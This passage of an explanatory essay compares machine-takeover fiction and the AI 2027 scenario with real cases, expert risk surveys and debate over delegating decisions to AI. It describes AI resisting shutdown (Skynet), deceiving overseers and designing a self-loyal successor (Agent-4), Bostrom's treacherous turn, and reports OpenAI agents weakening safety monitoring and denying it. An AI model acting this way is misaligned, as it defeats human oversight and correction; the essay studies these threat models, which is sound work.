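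Within the play, Čapek raises a doubt about whether Helena's request was the decisive step. Gall changed only a few hundred robots, and Busman, who runs the company's business side, thinks so few can hardly have mattered. He blames the enormous number of robots the company sold to meet worldwide demand. Governments had also armed robots and used them as soldiers, so when the robots turned on people, nobody was left who could beat them.

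In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), the American military connects a computer network called Skynet to its weapons and trusts it to run them. Skynet decides that all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war. In the 1991 sequel, its operators panic when it becomes self-aware and try to switch it off. Skynet then fires missiles at Russia, knowing that Russia will fire back at the United States. The armed robots that made the films famous come later, to hunt the survivors, after Skynet has already won most of the war with weapons that people gave it.

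### Stories without an uprising

*Colossus*, D. F. Jones's 1966 novel, which became a film in 1970, is about a handover of power. The American president gives a computer sole command of the country's nuclear missiles because it will never panic or act in anger. Its builders have sealed it off so that nobody can tamper with it, which also prevents them from correcting it. Colossus discovers a similar Soviet machine and insists on a link with it. When the two governments cut the link, the machines launch missiles until the governments restore it. After that, Colossus can rule mostly by threats. A merger official would have found that Colossus had decisive influence on the first day, before it had threatened anyone, because being able to use the power is enough.

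In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people depend on a machine that has no desires, and this happened without a decisive step or anyone seizing power. They live alone in underground rooms, and the Machine supplies their food, air, music and conversation. Each engineer knows one part of it, but nobody understands the whole. When the music starts to go wrong, listeners complain to a committee in charge of repairs, but the repair equipment needs repairing too. People get used to each new fault until the Machine stops and they die.

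Isaac Asimov imagined machines that rule well. In "Evidence" (1946), a story Milei used in his reply to Harari, an opponent accuses Stephen Byerley, a candidate for mayor, of being a robot. Asimov's robots cannot harm humans, so Byerley seems to prove he is human by punching a heckler. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin later points out that the heckler could have been another robot. Byerley gains power by winning an ordinary election, whether or not he is a robot.

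By "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), Byerley leads a world government and four Machines plan the economy. Small problems have appeared, such as a delayed canal and a surplus of steel. Byerley suspects that opponents of the Machines are ignoring the Machines' instructions. Calvin explains that the Machines cause the small losses on purpose, to move their opponents out of important jobs. Anyone can still override a recommendation, but it makes no difference because the Machines allow for disobedience in their plans.

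The physicist Max Tegmark opens *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story about a group of employees, the Omega Team, who secretly build Prometheus, an AI that is very good at designing better AI. They use it to earn money from small online jobs, then from films, and then from inventions that they sell through apparently unrelated companies. They build trusted news channels, use them to shift politics in many countries, and end up running the world. Their decisive step is to hide their lead long enough to make money from it. Because people rule at the end, the story is closer to the warnings about AI-enabled coups than to *The Terminator*, though Tegmark later considers how Prometheus might break free.

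### AI 2027

In April 2025, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a forecast told as a story, with dates and supporting estimates. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its programming and then its research. By September 2027, it is running about 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, each thinking roughly 50 times as fast as a person. While a committee spends a week discussing a problem, each copy can do almost a year's worth of work on it.

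Agent-4 gains influence over the company because it does most of the research, including the research meant to keep AI under control. The company's researchers can no longer follow the work, and they find signs that Agent-4 has been deceiving them. Someone leaks a memo to the press, and the government and the company form a joint committee to oversee the project. With China only a few months behind, the committee must decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

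In one ending, the committee carries on. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company. Officials come to rely on Agent-5's excellent advice and let it into more of the government and military. It then agrees to a sham peace treaty with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, the committee slows down, catches Agent-4 lying and replaces it with a model whose reasoning people can read. That leaves a very small group in control of the most powerful AI in the world.

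In the first ending of AI 2027, the decisive step is letting a suspect AI design the next one. The plot reaches that step by 2027 only if research speeds up enormously. Suppose researchers spend 20% of their time waiting for experiments that AI cannot speed up, and AI makes the rest of their work 50 times faster. Research overall would then be only about 4.6 times faster. AI 2027 replies that better researchers would also choose better experiments and need fewer of them. The plot also depends on training giving the AI hidden aims, tests missing how serious those aims are, and leaders fearing China more than their own AI.

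A critic writing as titotal attacked the original timeline in June 2025. The forecast relied partly on a curve for the length of tasks AI can complete, in which each doubling takes about 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, ten doublings take 33 months instead of 50, and twenty take 44 months instead of 100. The curve reaches infinity at month 50, however short the tasks were at the start. The forecast date therefore depends heavily on the curve's assumed shape, for which titotal found little support in past data. The authors corrected some of the problems.

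They have since moved their forecasts both later and earlier. When they published, they considered 2027 the most likely single year, though Kokotajlo's median was already 2028. Their new forecasting model in December 2025 gave a date for fully automated programming about three years later than the April version's. Early in 2026, they graded their predictions for 2025 and found that progress had been roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. That spring, they moved their dates earlier because new AI models were handling longer tasks than expected.

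Part of the story in "AI 2027" is behind schedule. In the story, AI makes OpenBrain's research 50% faster by early 2026, but in October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. One of its executives was more positive a month later. Other parts look closer to real events. OpenAI's agents have weakened the company's safety monitoring, and one falsely denied it. However, Agent-4 does this sort of thing as part of a plan, and nobody has shown that OpenAI's agents had one.

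Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepted much of the forecast for the sake of argument but objected to its ending. He argued that if AI could design such weapons by 2030, people would also have far better defences by then, such as air filtering and early detection of new diseases. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, dispute a much earlier step in the forecast. They expect organisations to take decades to adopt AI for important work, and they think people can limit how much power it gets along the way. The US military put Claude on its classified networks faster than that, but it was also able to order Claude's removal.

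### How the stories compare with real cases

| Story | How machines gain power | Closest real case | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* | They do nearly all the work and the fighting | Maven, Ukraine's drones | People approve the strikes and repair the weapons |
| *Colossus* | A president gives up the ability to switch it off | Claude at the Pentagon | Hegseth set a date for replacing it |
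| *The Machine Stops* | People forget how to live without it | Clinicians who detected fewer tumours unaided after using AI | Many doctors still have the skill |
| "The Evitable Conflict" | Machines plan around people who disobey | OpenAI's agents weakening its monitoring | OpenAI found out and could act |
| *Life 3.0* | A secret AI makes its owners rich | Laboratories' unreleased models | Rivals have models nearly as good |
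| *AI 2027* | AI designs a successor loyal to itself | Laboratories where AI writes most of the code | At DeepMind, people still contribute to most changes |

The real cases are all much milder. They show that the first part of each mechanism exists, but they are little evidence of whether the rest would follow. In most rows, the difference could also change without anyone announcing it. For example, DeepMind's engineers could contribute to fewer changes each year without any single year looking like the start of a takeover.

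RealPage and Robodebt have no good match in fiction, because a novelist would struggle to make a villain out of an average.

### What seems implausible

Critics usually complain that the machines in the familiar stories have human motives. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that these stories project a domineering man's psychology onto intelligence, and that being clever is separate from wanting to dominate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also treats "Will AI hate humanity?" as the wrong question, but does not conclude that AI is therefore safe. Money, computing power and the ability to keep running would help with almost any task, so a system might seek them without hating anyone. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if someone has switched it off. A goal that shutdown would block is therefore enough to explain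 Skynet's response to the attempted shutdown, without hatred or pride. The paper also points out that this does not mean every capable AI would behave this way.

Open war is harder to defend as a forecast. It would last decades only if the two sides were almost equal, because a much weaker machine would lose and a much stronger one could win before people understood what was happening. That balance suits a film's plot but is unlikely to last when the machine can be copied. A system that already handled a government's payments and supplies would also have little reason to start a war.

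Many writers also doubt that there would be a single moment of revolt. Paul Christiano expected people to lose control through years of chasing easily measured goals, and gradual disempowerment needs no revolt. A sudden break is still conceivable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak to avoid being corrected, and stops once it is strong enough. Handing over formal authority can also take a single day, as in *Colossus*. According to the journalist David Hoffman, the Soviet Union considered a system that would launch its missiles automatically if its leaders were dead, but built one that left the last decision to officers in a bunker.

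The quiet scenarios are stories too, and critics can fairly ask for evidence of each step. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that every step needs its own argument, because evidence for one does not support the rest. If a scenario has eight steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole scenario has a 17% chance. Detail can make such a scenario seem more likely than it is. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the next year. Forecasters who read a version that also included a Soviet invasion of Poland gave a higher probability, although adding an event cannot make a prediction more likely.

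This counts against any particular plot more than against the general worry, because different plots can lead to the same outcome. Three independent scenarios with a 17% chance each would give a 43% chance that at least one came true. In practice the scenarios would share many assumptions, so that chance would be lower.

The quiet scenarios have better evidence for their early steps, since people have already delegated decisions and lost skills. There is almost no evidence for their last step, where the loss becomes permanent. They also rarely include dates, so their proponents can always say the decline is about to begin, whereas anyone can check *AI 2027* against its timeline.

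### What experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming no new safety measures and once assuming practical, cost-effective ones.

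The study's category for concentrated power covers AI-driven concentration of power and resources among those who own or have access to powerful AI, and the resulting inequality. Experts estimated the chance of it causing catastrophe at 18% without new measures and 11% with them. For AI pursuing its own goals, they estimated about 17% and 9%. Without new measures, the two risks are practically tied, since the uncertainty range for concentrated power alone runs from 12% to 25%. But the experts expected practical measures to cut the risk from AI's own goals by nearly half, and the risk from concentrated power by less. One of them called concentrated power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies developing AI are often best placed to profit from it.

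Of the 24 risks, loss of human agency is the closest to domination through delegation. It means that people delegate key decisions to AI, or that AI makes decisions that reduce human control. It was not among the five most severe risks, which included concentrated power. Experts put its chance of catastrophe between 5% and 10% if practical measures are taken, again below concentrated power. One expert who chose it as a top concern expected it to be neglected, and feared that people would depend so heavily on millions of interacting agents that they could not "just turn it off".

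These figures are probabilities of catastrophe, not of AI taking over a government. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, about 0.1% of what the world produces in a year. An authoritarian takeover counted as "severe", one level lower, unless it was global or locked in. Nobody asked the experts for an overall probability, and the figures cannot simply be combined because the risks overlap heavily. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, which would imply at least an 85% chance of one or more by 2030 if the risks were independent.

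The experts may also have been unusually worried, because some nominated themselves and each rated the risks they worked on. Forecasting tournaments that used a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The difference in definition probably explains most of that gap, but specialists also tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do.

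The severity scale may also favour dramatic risks. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that deaths from an attack are easier to picture on such a scale than gradual social change. The events of *The Terminator* would get the top score on a scale of deaths and dollars, but the first hundred years of *The Machine Stops* might not register.

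The loss of human agency was more prominent in a survey with a different design. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), at Elon University in North Carolina, collected about 300 pages of essays and comments from experts, and this loss was their greatest worry. In an essay, people can describe a slow change without fitting it to a scale, but those who choose to write one may feel strongly about the subject. About 7% of respondents said a language model had significantly affected their answer.

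MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Delphi study, suggests that guardrails on AI models alone may not solve some problems, which may also need competition policy and labour protections. This applies well to concentrated power, because an AI that obeys its owner does not restrain them.

### The case for handing over decisions

Some people think that capable AI should make more decisions. Good evidence shows that simple formulas often predict better than experts. A 2000 meta-analysis by William Grove and four co-authors compared the two in 136 studies of medical and psychological predictions. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts clearly did better in only eight studies. The idea of giving machines more decisions also has some public support. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Madrid, 51% of European respondents supported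 replacing some members of their national parliament with an algorithm.

Human review can make a good system worse. Suppose software decides 100 cases and gets five wrong. A reviewer disagrees with it in 20 cases, including four of the five errors. If she overrides it every time, she corrects four mistakes and makes 16 new ones, so the number of errors rises from five to 17. Someone who cares about the people in those cases has a reason to want her to stop overriding the software.

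But the example assumes that everyone agrees on what a wrong decision is. A formula can predict who will miss a court date better than a judge can, but it cannot settle how many innocent people a country should jail to prevent one crime. The software could also be right 95% of the time overall but always wrong about casual workers, whom Robodebt's averaging often got wrong. The philosopher John Danaher argues that people have a claim to understand and take part in the decisions that govern them, and that they cannot do either if the reasons are too complex for anyone to follow. This objection would apply even to very accurate systems. It also applies to Asimov's Machines, which Calvin trusts to know what is best for humanity even though she admits that people cannot know what that is.

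Others argue that the handover will happen whether or not it is good. Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for work on how machines learn from rewards, said in 2023 that AI would inevitably succeed humans as the most powerful force on Earth, and that people should plan for this instead of resisting it. The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, argued in 2025 that competition will bring full automation whether or not people want it. They would profit from it, but the competitive pressure they describe is real, for example between two insurers competing on price.

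Competition makes some delegation very likely, but it does not determine which decisions people hand over first, who owns the AI or whether people can take the decisions back. Governments have kept human cloning off the market for decades, although that was easier because cloning people would have earned far less money than AI does. Believing that AI will inevitably take over can also help make it happen, because organizations that expect never to need trained staff again will not pay to keep them.

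Most of the practical advantages do not require a permanent handover. A benefits office could let software decide simple claims for two years, keep enough caseworkers to take the work back, and have independent experts check a random sample of decisions by the software and the caseworkers. Keeping those caseworkers would waste some money if the software did better, but it would let the office reverse the change if the software did worse.
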